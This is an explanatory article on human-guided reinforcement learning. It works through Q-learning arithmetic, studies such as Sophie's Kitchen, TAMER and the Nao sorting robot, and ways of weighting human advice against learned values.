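# Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning: Steering an Agent's Attention and Actions While It Learns

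## What does it mean to guide a reinforcement learner before it acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to find out which actions lead to reward, and the reward may arrive many steps later. In human-guided reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent guidance while it learns. Guidance is input that comes before an action and influences which action the agent takes next. The agent then acts, receives its reward and learns from it, much as it would alone.

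For example, a household robot might have to water a plant. It starts at a shelf, next to an empty watering can, and has five actions: pick up the can, go to the sink, fill the can, go to the plant, and pour. It receives a reward of 16 when water reaches the soil and 0 at every other step.

### How the agent learns without help

The *state* is the situation as the agent perceives it, for instance "at the sink, holding an empty can". A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.75, a reward of 16 that is two steps away is worth 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 9 now. Researchers call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process, and they assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

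Most of the methods that concern us revolve around one more quantity. A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. For a perfectly trained watering robot, pouring at the plant has a Q-value of 16, going to the plant with a full can has 12, and filling the can at the sink has 9. An untrained robot has none of these numbers. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, builds them up one step at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent makes this change:

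Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between the value estimated after the action and the value estimated before it, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate.

Suppose the half-trained robot fills the can at the sink, an action with a Q-value of 2. Filling brings no reward, and the highest Q-value in the new state is 8, for going to the plant. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.75, the new estimate of what filling is worth is 0 + 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the Q-value rises to 2 + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 3.2. This is still far below the correct value of 9, partly because the Q-value for going to the plant should have been 12 instead of 8. Repeating the task corrects both Q-values.

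The same arithmetic shows why learning starts so slowly. If every Q-value begins at zero, they all stay at zero until the robot first waters the plant. That first success raises only the value of pouring at the plant, from 0 to 4.8. The preceding step gains value only when the robot follows the same route again. Much of the time a human guide can save is in this early stage.

Q-values alone do not settle what to do. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current Q-value will go on repeating it and may never discover that a lower-rated one is better, as Poole and Mackworth, in *Exploration and Exploitation*, explain. So agents mix in some exploration. Under the *ε-greedy* rule the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best-rated one. With five actions and ε at 0.1, the favourite gets 92 per cent of the choices and each of the others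 gets 2 per cent, however promising or hopeless it looks. The *softmax* rule grades the choice instead:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summed over all actions b

The temperature τ controls how randomly the agent chooses actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses an action about 14 per cent as often as one whose Q-value is two points higher. At a temperature of 4, the figure is about 61 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

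A close relative of Q-learning, SARSA, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually selects in the new state, so the formula has no maximum. Suppose the robot has just filled the can and then, while exploring, pours the water back into the sink, an action with a Q-value of 0. Q-learning raises the value of filling from 2 to 3.2, as before, but SARSA lowers it to 1.4. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and sometimes steps at random. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer path further back because its values take the agent's random steps into account.

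This difference matters once a person influences the agent's actions. The *behaviour policy* is the rule that determines which actions the agent carries out during training, including any human influence. *Off-policy learning* means learning the value of one policy from experience produced by another. Q-learning is off-policy, so even if the robot goes to the sink only because a person told it to, it still learns the value of going there and acting well afterwards. SARSA is on-policy, so the values it learns also reflect the person's habits. The off-policy guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, a condition called *coverage*, and a human guide can easily interfere with that.

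### Where guidance sits among other kinds of human input

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, classify human input to a learning agent by how it reaches the agent. If the person carries out the task, the input is a demonstration. They call everything else advice. General advice holds whatever the agent is doing and can arrive before training, while contextual advice only makes sense at a particular moment. Contextual advice is guidance if it concerns the coming action and feedback if it concerns a past one.

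| Input | When it comes | With the watering robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object guidance | Before an action | The person points at the sink, and the robot considers only actions that involve the sink |
| Action advice | Before an action | "Fill the can now" |
| Evaluative feedback | After an action | The robot empties the can into the sink, and the person presses a "bad" button |
| Corrective feedback | After an action | "You should have gone to the plant" |
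| Demonstration | In place of the agent's own choices | The person steers the robot through the whole job with a joystick |
| General rules | Usually before training | "If the can is empty, go to the sink" |

Of these inputs, evaluative feedback requires the least from the person, who only has to tell good behaviour from bad. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a system that learns from such ratings, in which the trained agent outperformed its trainers at the task. But a rating carries little information. If a robot has five possible actions, a person could rate its choices "bad" four times in the same state without telling it which action to take. Corrective feedback gives the robot the right action, but one step late, so the robot has to associate the correction with the state it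 has just left.

Guidance comes early enough to prevent a wasted try, but the person has to know a useful next step and communicate it before the moment passes. Najar and Chetouani note that this becomes hard in fast-moving tasks, where they think demonstration suits better. General rules don't require the person to be present, but they do require foresight and some knowledge of the robot's sensors and motors. As written, the harmless-looking rule in the table sends the robot to the sink while the can is still on the shelf.

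Some of these categories overlap. A person who steers a robot by joystick is giving it action advice at every step, but this counts as a demonstration because the robot cannot choose whether to follow the advice. An *intervention*, in which a person briefly takes over or replaces the agent's action during training, falls somewhere between advice and demonstration.

The literature uses terms much less consistently than the table does. Najar and Chetouani cite papers in which "advice" means suggested actions, preferences between states, explanations, feedback or demonstrations. They find "guidance" used in at least three senses: any human steering of the learning process, input that biases exploration, and the suggestion of a limited set of actions. The last and narrowest sense covers object guidance and action advice. They call action advice "contextual instruction" and point out that Cruz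 and colleagues used both "advice" and "guidance" for it in a single 2015 paper.

The meaning of "human guidance" can change even within one research group. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues treated demonstration as the most common form of human guidance and wrote that the other forms they covered "can be seen as feedback". In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) used "guidance" only for input other than reward functions and explicit demonstrations of actions, including ratings, preferences between two recorded attempts, high-level goals, recordings without action labels, and human attention. The 2019 survey also classes as evaluative feedback a scheme in which a person watches training and blocks catastrophic actions, on the grounds that a block amounts to strong negative feedback, although its timing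 makes it an intervention. Because usage varies, a reader who sees "human guidance" in a title should check what the person did and when.

### Telling machines things, from 1950 to 1996

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In a 1950 passage that Najar and Chetouani quote, Alan Turing imagined teaching a machine as one teaches a child: "Things would be pointed out and named". The computer scientist John McCarthy made the first detailed proposal at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958. His paper, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), described an "advice taker", a program that a person could improve just by making statements to it. In the paper's worked example, the program is given the facts that its user is at a desk at home, that the car is at home too, and that one can walk within a home and drive within a county. When told that the user wants to be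 at the airport, it deduces that he should walk to the car and drive.

McCarthy's argument for telling a machine what to do, rather than leaving it to trial and error, still applies. He wrote that one could let a machine generate arbitrary behaviours and test them, but that the density of interesting ones is "incredibly low". The advice taker was only a plan, and in the discussion afterwards the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". The programming language that became Lisp was being developed for writing the advice taker, according to an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. The first advice-taking system that anyone built, a card player that Hayes-Roth and colleagues described in 1981, took its advice as Lisp expressions.

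None of this involved learning from reward. Researchers combined human guidance with reinforcement learning in the 1990s. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four points at which human input can enter a reinforcement learner: the reward, the value function, the policy, and the choice of the current action. By their account, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) worked through the reward by giving a bonus to actions that a teacher proposed as the agent went along. Maclin and Shavlik (1996) worked through the value function. Their system, RATLE, translated written if-then rules and loops into the neural network that computed its Q-values. Q-learning continued to train that network, so later experience could revise the rules' effect.

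Guidance in the narrow sense uses the last of the four points, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing. The person changes the agent's next action but not its stored values, so the agent still learns the value of the suggested action from the rewards that follow. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tested this approach with ordinary users in 2006, in a simulated kitchen called Sophie's Kitchen. The approach is attractive for safety because a bad suggestion wastes some steps but does not put a false value in the agent's memory. One weakness is that the agent learns nothing about the actions the person steers it away from.

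### What guidance saves and what it can hide

Guidance can greatly reduce the number of attempts the watering robot needs. The obvious route takes five correct choices: pick up the can, go to the sink, fill it, go to the plant, pour. A robot that chooses at random among five actions gets all five right once in 3,125 attempts. It can also reach the goal by detours, so the real wait is shorter. If a person narrows every choice to two actions, the odds become one in 32. If the person names each action, the robot succeeds on the first attempt. Without guidance, larger tasks take far more attempts. Zhang and colleagues remark in the 2019 survey that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a video game, and on a physical robot, random exploration can also be dangerous.

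Now suppose there is a second tap behind the plant that the person does not know about. The robot could save a step by picking up the can, going straight to the plant, filling the can there and pouring. With the empty can in hand, going to the plant is worth 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 9, while going to the sink is worth only 6.75. A robot left to explore will eventually try to fill an empty can at the plant and discover the tap, but it won't if the person tells it to go to the sink every time and it always obeys.

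The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues cites a 2017 result by David Silver and colleagues, whose program learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It outperformed an earlier program that had started from human demonstrations, imitating expert moves. The result shows that good human play can be a worse starting point than none when a learner can explore widely at little risk. It doesn't show that robots should learn without guidance, because a robot at a sink can't practice millions of times without risk, as a Go program can.

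The robot's chance of finding the unknown tap therefore depends on how strictly it follows the guidance. An *action filter* removes every action the guidance does not allow, so the robot cannot take the shorter route for as long as the person keeps sending it to the sink. A *soft bias* makes the advised action more likely without ruling out the others, so the robot can still find the shorter route, but it will make some pointless trips to the plant in every home with only one tap.

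## Why give people a separate way to guide, and how does it change Q-learning?

Thomaz and Breazeal asked players of a computer game to train a simulated robot by rewarding or punishing what it had just done. Most players also used rewards to show the robot what to do next, but ordinary Q-learning wrongly credits such a reward to the action the robot has just taken. So Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a second signal, only for guidance, and added an action filter to the step in which the agent chooses what to do.

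### The cake task

The game is Sophie's Kitchen, and the robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right to face the next location, pick up an object there, put down the object it is holding, or use that object on another one there. It can hold only one object at a time. To finish, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven.

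The recipe is short, but learning it takes a beginner a long time. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis at MIT, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions, ten of them turns. The bowl can be in five conditions, from empty to mixed, the tray can be in three, and each object can be in any of several places. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) puts the total at about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some of these are disaster states. If Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, for example, it receives a reward of −1, the attempt ends and everything returns to the shelf. Every state short of the goal also carries a reward of −0.04, which favours short routes.

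Sophie learned by standard Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, the same settings as the watering robot. The player added rewards with the mouse. Dragging it up made a box greener, dragging it down made it redder, and releasing the button sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1. Sophie did not pause while the player chose the number.

In the first version of the game, players could also mark a reward as being about a particular object by starting the drag on that object. Thomaz and her colleagues included this to find out what people wanted to comment on. It didn't affect learning, because the algorithm applied every reward to the last action and the situation as a whole.

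### What the players used the rewards for

Eighteen people played the first version in the laboratory. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were told in the instructions that they could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, then received $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake it could bake without them. All but one taught it the task.

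Under the instructions, each object reward should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half did. Those eight were often doing something other than commenting on the last action. To find out what, Thomaz and colleagues counted the rewards that players gave to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Putting an empty bowl back on the shelf doesn't help bake a cake, so these rewards were unlikely to be praise for a past action. Players probably meant that Sophie should pick up the object next. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one such reward.

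*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an early account of the study, explains why the other objects would not have worked as a test. Some players had Sophie put ingredients away after using them, so a reward for flour on the shelf might have been praise for tidying up.

In the interviews, many players confirmed that they had used object rewards to show Sophie which object to use next or which one to avoid. Some correctly added that it "didn't seem to work". Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to Sophie.

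This is good evidence that most of the players tried, at least once, to steer Sophie with a reward. It is much weaker evidence of how often they did so, because it comes from one kind of scene, and a single click on an empty bowl was enough to put a player among the 15. Some of the players who were confused about object rewards may have clicked on the bowl to see what would happen. The instructions also encouraged pointing by describing a click on an object as a way to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", and the players had no other way to ask for anything. On the other hand, the test misses every player who thought "now the bowl" while sending an ordinary green box, because that kind of reward doesn't show what it was about. The share of all rewards that were meant as guidance could therefore be small or large.

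Many players tried object rewards in the first quarter of training but had stopped using them by the last, which suggests that they had a definite expectation and gave it up. They stayed interested in giving rewards overall, sending an average of 0.77 per action, and this ratio rose through the first three quarters of training as they saw Sophie improve. The misdirected rewards were therefore probably concentrated near the start, when nearly all the Q-values were still close to zero and a single stray reward could outweigh everything else Sophie had learned.

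About 70 per cent of the players' rewards were positive. Most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suspected that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they stopped sending negative rewards because these produced no visible reaction. Pointing ahead could also be part of the explanation, since it is more useful to point at the one object you want than at any of the other four.

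### Feedback on what a robot is about to do

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) reports the same habit in tests of TAMER, the framework on which Deep TAMER is based. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much reward a person would give for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The tests support the finding from Sophie's Kitchen, although they were informal and Breazeal worked on both projects.

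Knox and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the habit, that people infer what a robot intends to do and judge the intention. In their examples, an onlooker would sound alarmed at a child walking towards a dangerous street or a dog inching towards a steak, although neither has done anything wrong yet.

On this account the person is judging the learner's own plan, whereas a player who clicks on the bowl is proposing one. The two can be hard to tell apart. MIT Media Lab's summary page for the game, *Sophie's Kitchen*, describes guidance as encouragement for future actions "that seem likely to happen", which fits either account. Players who clicked on the empty bowl seem to have been proposing a plan, because Sophie showed little sign of its next action in the first version of the game and so gave them hardly any plan to judge.

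Knox and colleagues changed TAMER so that people could judge an action before the robot took it. Their wheeled robot, Nexi, has five actions: forward, backward, left, right and stay. While it carries out one action, it announces the next one aloud ("left"). The trainer has two buttons for praising or criticising the current action and two more for the announced one. When the trainer judges the announced action, the system stores that action, the state in which Nexi is expected to take it, and the trainer's reward. These examples are added to the rest of the training data, so Nexi can learn to avoid an action without ever having taken it.

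This was a prototype, and Knox and colleagues had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons. Still, it is informative that they arrived at the same kind of remedy as Thomaz and Breazeal, which was to use separate signals for feedback on the past and guidance about the future. They hoped to return later to a single spoken channel, with the robot telling the two apart by the pitch and volume of the voice.

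### What a misdirected reward does to the Q-values

Suppose that Sophie, early in training, picks up the eggs and puts them straight back on the shelf. The player wants it to take the bowl next, so the player clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of +1. Sophie's last action was putting down the eggs, and Q-learning credits that action. If its Q-value was 0, and so were the Q-values of everything Sophie could do next, the update is as follows, leaving aside the small cost per step:

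Q(at the shelf holding the eggs, put down the eggs) ← 0 + 0.3 × [1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.3

Picking up the bowl, the action the player wanted, still has a Q-value of 0.

The error then spreads backwards. The next time Sophie happens to pick up the eggs, it arrives in a state where the best action appears to be worth 0.3, so the Q-value of picking up the eggs rises too, to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Picking up the eggs is now the best-rated of the seven actions at the shelf, and putting them back is the best-rated action once it is holding them. The penalty per step lowers these values, but slowly. If the player sends nothing more, an agent that strictly takes its best-rated action will pick up the eggs and put them back eight times in a row before the penalties cancel out that single reward.

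A persistent player makes the problem worse. Each time the player clicks on the bowl while Sophie stands empty-handed at the shelf, Q-learning rewards the action that led to that state, which was often putting something back.

If a player sent two rewards within one of Sophie's steps, the algorithm used only the second, so praise could replace criticism. For example, a player who sent a red message about the eggs and then quickly sent a green one on the bowl would have cancelled the criticism and rewarded the mistake.

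Crediting rewards to the next action instead of the last one would not fix this, because ordinary praise would then be credited to the wrong action. The players meant some rewards one way and some the other, so any fixed rule will get some of them wrong. TAMER has the same difficulty. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a later study by Knox, Stone and Breazeal with the robot Nexi, the system credits each reward to what the robot was doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. This allows for a person's reaction time, but a reward meant for the next action is still credited to the previous one. Some rewards in the study were also misdirected because Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action. In the meantime, the trainer could be judging a different action from the one the system had recorded. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by making each action last long enough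 for the trainer to see it and respond, which meant 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for anything else.

### The second mouse button

For the second version of Sophie's Kitchen, Thomaz and Breazeal removed the object rewards and let people give guidance with the right mouse button. A right click drew a yellow square, and if the square was on an object, that object became the guidance. The instructions described this as a way to say "Pay attention to this!" The left button still sent rewards for what Sophie had just done.

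Thomaz and Breazeal added a step at the front of the Q-learning loop, in which the agent looks for guidance. In the version that Thomaz sets out in her thesis, each round goes like this:

1. The agent waits 1.5 seconds for guidance.
2. If the player clicks on an object during the wait, the agent stores that object as g.
3. If it has received guidance, it chooses at random among the actions that contain g.
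4. If it has not, it chooses an action with the help of its Q-values.
5. It carries out the action and observes the new state.
6. After a short delay, in which the player can send a reward, it reads the reward.
7. It updates the Q-value of the action with the usual formula.

The wait in the first line adds 42 seconds over the 28 actions of Thomaz's sample sequence, whether or not the player has anything to suggest. But without it, Sophie would often have acted before the player could click. Thomaz and Breazeal also tried to make better use of the pause by having Sophie look at the objects it was considering.

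In the second line, the agent stores only the object from the player's message, with no number attached and no record of whether the player is confident. If the player clicks twice during the wait, the second object replaces the first.

The third line is the action filter. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions with equal probability. It ignores their Q-values for that round, even if Sophie has already learned that one of those actions is useful and another is useless.

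The last line is the same as in Q-learning without a human guide, so guidance stays separate from reward. Suppose the player clicks on the flour at the start of training, Sophie picks it up, and the player sends no reward. The only reward is the step cost, so the Q-value of picking up the flour changes from 0 to 0.3 × (−0.04), or −0.012. Although Sophie did what the player wanted, the action now has a slightly lower Q-value than the ones Sophie hasn't tried, so without guidance Sophie would favour a different action in the same state.

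The Q-value can increase only through a reward, either one that the player sends afterwards or one that propagates back from a finished cake. If the player follows the click on the flour with a reward of +1, the Q-value of picking up the flour rises to about 0.3. Putting back the eggs got the same increase in the earlier example, but now the increase goes to the right action.

A separate button also lets the player see a result sooner. In standard Q-learning, a reward has no visible effect until the agent returns to the same state, which may take a long time. Players had given up on object rewards because nothing seemed to happen. With the right mouse button, Sophie does something with the chosen object almost at once, if possible. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) reported significant improvements in learning on several measures in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion to the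 paper on the first study with the same main title.

### Two descriptions of unguided choice

Thomaz gives two versions of the algorithm's fourth line. In the text of her thesis, an agent without guidance chooses at random among the actions whose Q-values are within a bound β of the highest. In her pseudocode, the agent chooses at random from all the actions, weighted by their Q-values. For example, if three actions have Q-values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the bound is 0.05, the rule in the text always picks the first action. The rule in the pseudocode picks the three actions 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, if the weights are proportional to the Q-values.

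Weighting must also handle negative Q-values, which are common in a game where every step carries a penalty and a player can send rewards as low as −1. The pseudocode doesn't show how.

The earlier accounts of the game match the text. Thomaz and colleagues describe a "greedy" agent that chooses among the top-rated actions within β, and the 2005 account of the modified algorithm has the same rule with a different letter for the bound. So Sophie probably worked that way, though another programmer would most likely copy the pseudocode.

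The difference affects exploration. An agent that sticks to its top-rated actions gets stuck easily, as the example with the eggs shows, and then depends on the player to get it out. An agent that makes a weighted choice tries actions with middling Q-values more often, but it also keeps taking poor actions long after it has evidence against them.

### How many actions a click leaves

At the start of the task, Sophie has nothing in its hands and all five objects are in front of it. Its seven actions are to pick up the flour, eggs, spoon, bowl or tray, and to turn left or right. If it chose among these with equal probability, it would pick up the flour about 14 per cent of the time. If the player clicks on the flour, Sophie picks it up, because that is the only action involving the flour.

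In this state, then, object guidance works exactly like action advice. The player names a thing, but the game's rules allow Sophie to do only one thing with it. How often this happens follows from the rules, if an action such as "use the flour on the bowl" contains both the flour and the bowl:

| Situation | Actions available | Player clicks on | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shelf with nothing in hand and all five objects there | 7 | The flour | 1: pick it up |
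| At the shelf holding the flour, with the other four objects there | 7 | The bowl | 1: use the flour on the bowl |
| The same | 7 | The flour | 5: put it down, or use it on any of the other four |
| At the table with nothing in hand, and every object on the shelf | 2 | The flour | 0 |

After a click, Sophie has more than one action to choose from only if the player clicked the object Sophie is holding and something else is at the same location. If the player clicks another object within reach, exactly one action remains. If the object is out of reach, no actions remain, and the pseudocode has no rule for that case.

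The player also cannot use the yellow square to tell the agent to turn, since turning involves none of the five objects. In Thomaz's 28-action sequence, a well-chosen click would specify 13 of the actions exactly. For another five, which all involve putting something down, it would leave between two and five possibilities. For the ten turns, the player can only wait and perhaps send a reward afterwards. Guidance in Sophie's Kitchen is therefore mostly either exact or unavailable, although "directing attention" suggests something looser.

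### Moving the algorithm to a physical robot

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tried Thomaz and Breazeal's algorithm, which they call Interactive Reinforcement Learning, on a small humanoid robot called a Nao. The Nao sat at a table and had to sort magnetic objects into two cups, one for plain objects and one for patterned ones. It had eleven actions. It could take a picture of the table, and with either hand it could pick up an object, put it down, drop it into a cup, move left or move right. The teacher watched through a webcam and supplied all the rewards.

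In his thesis, Suay (2016) reports that they first used the original method of choosing actions, which he describes as a choice weighted by Q-values, the rule in Thomaz's pseudocode. With this method, the robot needed more than 80 minutes to learn the smaller version of the task, so they switched to ε-greedy choice. They started ε at 0.1 and, in the smaller task, reduced it to zero over 50 steps. The rule in Thomaz's text is much closer to ε-greedy choice than the pseudocode rule they started with.

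They also used the new ε-greedy rule for guided choices, which changes the effect of a click. Suppose the teacher clicks on the middle of the table and five actions remain. In Thomaz's algorithm, each has a 20 per cent chance of being chosen, whatever the agent has learned. With the ε-greedy rule, the robot nearly always takes the one it has learned to rate highest.

That helps if the Q-values are roughly right. But if an earlier misdirected reward has made a useless action look best, the teacher can click on the same spot repeatedly and mostly get that action. The agent would move past it sooner if it chose among the available actions with equal probability.

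Suay and Chernova set the robot's initial Q-values to 0.5 instead of 0, which helps with this to some extent. If the robot tries a new action, receives no reward and arrives in a new state, the Q-value of that action drops to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5), or about 0.46. Untried actions are still at 0.5, so the robot tends to work through the ones in a guided set, even after it stops making random choices.

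Suay's pseudocode also has a small gap where it selects the best-rated action. It takes the maximum over Q-values without specifying that only guided actions count. Followed literally, the pseudocode would let a click affect only the random choices, which are one in ten at the start and none after step 50. But his prose description makes it clear enough that guidance restricts the choice to actions related to the target.

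The second change deals with clicks for actions that the robot cannot do yet. For example, the robot has to take a picture before it can know whether there is an object to pick up. If none of the actions belonging to a click is physically possible, the robot ignores the click and chooses from all its available actions. This is the rule that was missing for the last row of the table above. However, a teacher who clicks at a bad moment may see the robot do something unrelated and not know why.

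The third change was in what the teacher could click on. In place of objects, the screen showed five rectangles, and Suay and Chernova decided in advance which actions belonged to each:

| Rectangle | Actions it allows |
|---|---|
| Left side of the table | 2: move the left hand left, or drop what it holds |
| Middle of the table | 5: pick up or put down with either hand, or take a picture |
| Right side of the table | 2: move the right hand right, or drop what it holds |
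| Left shoulder | 5: everything the left hand can do |
| Right shoulder | 5: everything the right hand can do |

They did this so that guidance would always shorten the list of actions but never reduce it to one. The guarantee applies before the robot removes physically impossible actions. If someone clicks on the right side of the table while the right hand is empty, presumably only the movement remains, since there is nothing to drop.

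### What the number of remaining actions decides

Suay explains why guidance should narrow the robot's choices without reducing them to one action. A click that leaves many actions hardly helps, because the robot still has to search among them. But if the click leaves only one, the person has made the decision, and the method becomes learning from demonstration. The robot then stops exploring, can't learn anything better than the person's choices, and learns little about what to do in states the person never led it into.

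This argument is strongest when a person guides every step. Someone who guides only occasionally leaves the agent free on all the other steps, and in Sophie's Kitchen the player cannot guide the turns at all. But the argument still holds within any single state, as it did for the watering robot that was always sent to the sink.

Thomaz's own sample sequence shows how that could keep Sophie from finding a shorter solution. In the sequence, Sophie carries the bowl to the table and then fetches the ingredients one at a time, as a person might in a real kitchen. As the rules read, Sophie could do all the mixing at the shelf, where everything already is, and have the tray in the oven after 15 actions instead of 28. If a player clicks on the bowl at the start of every attempt, Sophie never tries the flour first and so can't find this particular route. With a looser filter that allowed two or three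 pick-ups, Sophie would sometimes start with the flour, but would also use some attempts on unproductive starts.

The number of actions left also determines how much the person has to know. A player using a filter that leaves one action needs to know the correct next move. The teacher who clicks on the Nao's right shoulder only needs to know that the right hand should do something. But a vague click leaves most of the search to the robot, and each wrong guess takes time. In the larger version of the sorting task, one action took 9.8 seconds on average.

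Suay and Chernova did not compare lists of different lengths, and Suay left the effect of list length to further study. Their lists of two to five actions are a reasonable compromise for a robot with eleven actions, but someone has to write the lists by hand for every new task. Thomaz's rule needs no such preparation, but the number of actions it leaves depends on what is within the agent's reach. Both methods filter actions rather than softly biasing the agent's choice among them.

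## How can advice be weighed against what the agent has already learned?

With an action filter, a person's suggestion overrides anything the agent has learned. Other rules combine a person's suggestion with the agent's Q-values, so the agent can reject the suggestion once it has enough evidence. These rules differ in how much evidence the agent needs and in whether the suggestion also changes what the agent learns.

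### A bonus at the moment of choice

A simple approach is to add a bonus to the Q-value of the advised action while the agent is choosing, and to leave the bonus out of the learning update. Heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which dates from 2004, works this way. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2012), in *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rule in general form. Apart from occasional random steps, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

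Q(s, a) + ξ H(s, a)^β

The heuristic function H gives the bonus for each action. The settings ξ and β control how much the bonus counts, and both are 1 in the simplest case. Bianchi and colleagues had in mind heuristics such as rules of thumb and solutions to earlier tasks, but the formula works equally well if a person names an action on the spot.

They wanted a bonus large enough to change the choice and otherwise as small as possible, to limit the error it could cause. So the advised action gets

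H = (highest Q-value in the state) − (Q-value of the advised action) + η

where η is a small positive number, and every other action gets 0. In their example, three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the advice favours the first, and η is 0.01. The bonus is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.01 = 0.21, which lifts the first action to 1.21, just above the third.

As the agent learns, its choice of action can depend on whether it keeps that bonus or recalculates it. Suppose the third action's Q-value rises to 1.3. If the bonus is still 0.21, the advised first action scores 1.21, so the agent takes the third. With a fixed bonus, the agent overrules the advice whenever another action's Q-value exceeds the advised action's by more than the bonus.

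If the agent recalculates, the bonus becomes 0.31 and the first action scores 1.31. If the third action's Q-value had risen to 1,000, the bonus would have grown to 999.01. An agent that recalculates at every step follows the advice whenever it isn't acting at random, no matter what it has learned. It is in effect using an action filter with some random steps.

The published formula uses the agent's current Q-values, so it describes the recalculated version. Bianchi and colleagues applied it to mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their heuristic was to push in whichever direction the car was already moving, and the exploration rate was 10 per cent. With ξ and β set to 1, an agent using the formula follows the heuristic at least nine times out of ten on average when the car is moving, throughout training.

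Lowering ξ over time lets the agent's own estimates influence its choices again, but the change can be sudden. In the example with three actions, reducing ξ from 1 to 0.95 shrinks the bonus to 0.1995. The advised action then scores 1.1995, less than the 1.2 of the agent's preferred action, so the agent stops following the advice. A larger η makes the change more gradual. If η were 0.2, the bonus would start at 0.4, and the agent wouldn't switch until ξ fell below 0.5.

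Bianchi and colleagues write that a designer can lower β for the same purpose, but this works only for bonuses above 1. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 would raise a bonus from 0.21 to 0.46.

The same bonus has a milder effect under the softmax rule. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with Q-values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 picks the first action, the advised one, 9 per cent of the time. Adding the bonus of 0.21 raises that to 45 per cent, while the agent picks the third action 40 per cent of the time. The bonus is fully a soft bias here, because the agent still weighs the advised action against the third.

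### Action biasing and control sharing

People can also influence an agent's later choices through ratings they gave earlier. In earlier tests, TAMER agents, which learn to predict a trainer's ratings, improved quickly, but agents that learned from the task's own reward often overtook them eventually. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) sought to combine TAMER's fast early learning with the better final performance of learning from reward. They tried eight ways of helping a reinforcement learner with the prediction model from a completed TAMER session, which gives an expected rating Ĥ(s, a) for each action. Two of the most successful, action biasing and control sharing, affect only how the agent chooses actions.

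In *action biasing*, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a)

where w is a weight. This is the choice rule of heuristically accelerated Q-learning with predicted ratings as the heuristic, as Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, point out. But the bonus doesn't grow to match the Q-values, so the agent can outweigh it. Ratings can also be negative, which lets a trainer warn the agent off one action without recommending another.

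When the watering robot is in the home with two taps, going to the plant with an empty can is worth 9 and going to the sink is worth 6.75. The trainer doesn't know about the second tap, and the model predicts a rating of 1 for the sink and 0 for the plant. With w at 4, the sink scores 10.75 and the plant scores 9, so the robot goes to the sink.

In the 2010 experiments, the weight shrank by 2 per cent after every attempt at the task. At that rate, the robot's weight falls from 4 to 2.23 after 29 attempts. This is just below the 2.25 difference between the two Q-values, so the robot starts using the second tap if it has already discovered it through random exploration.

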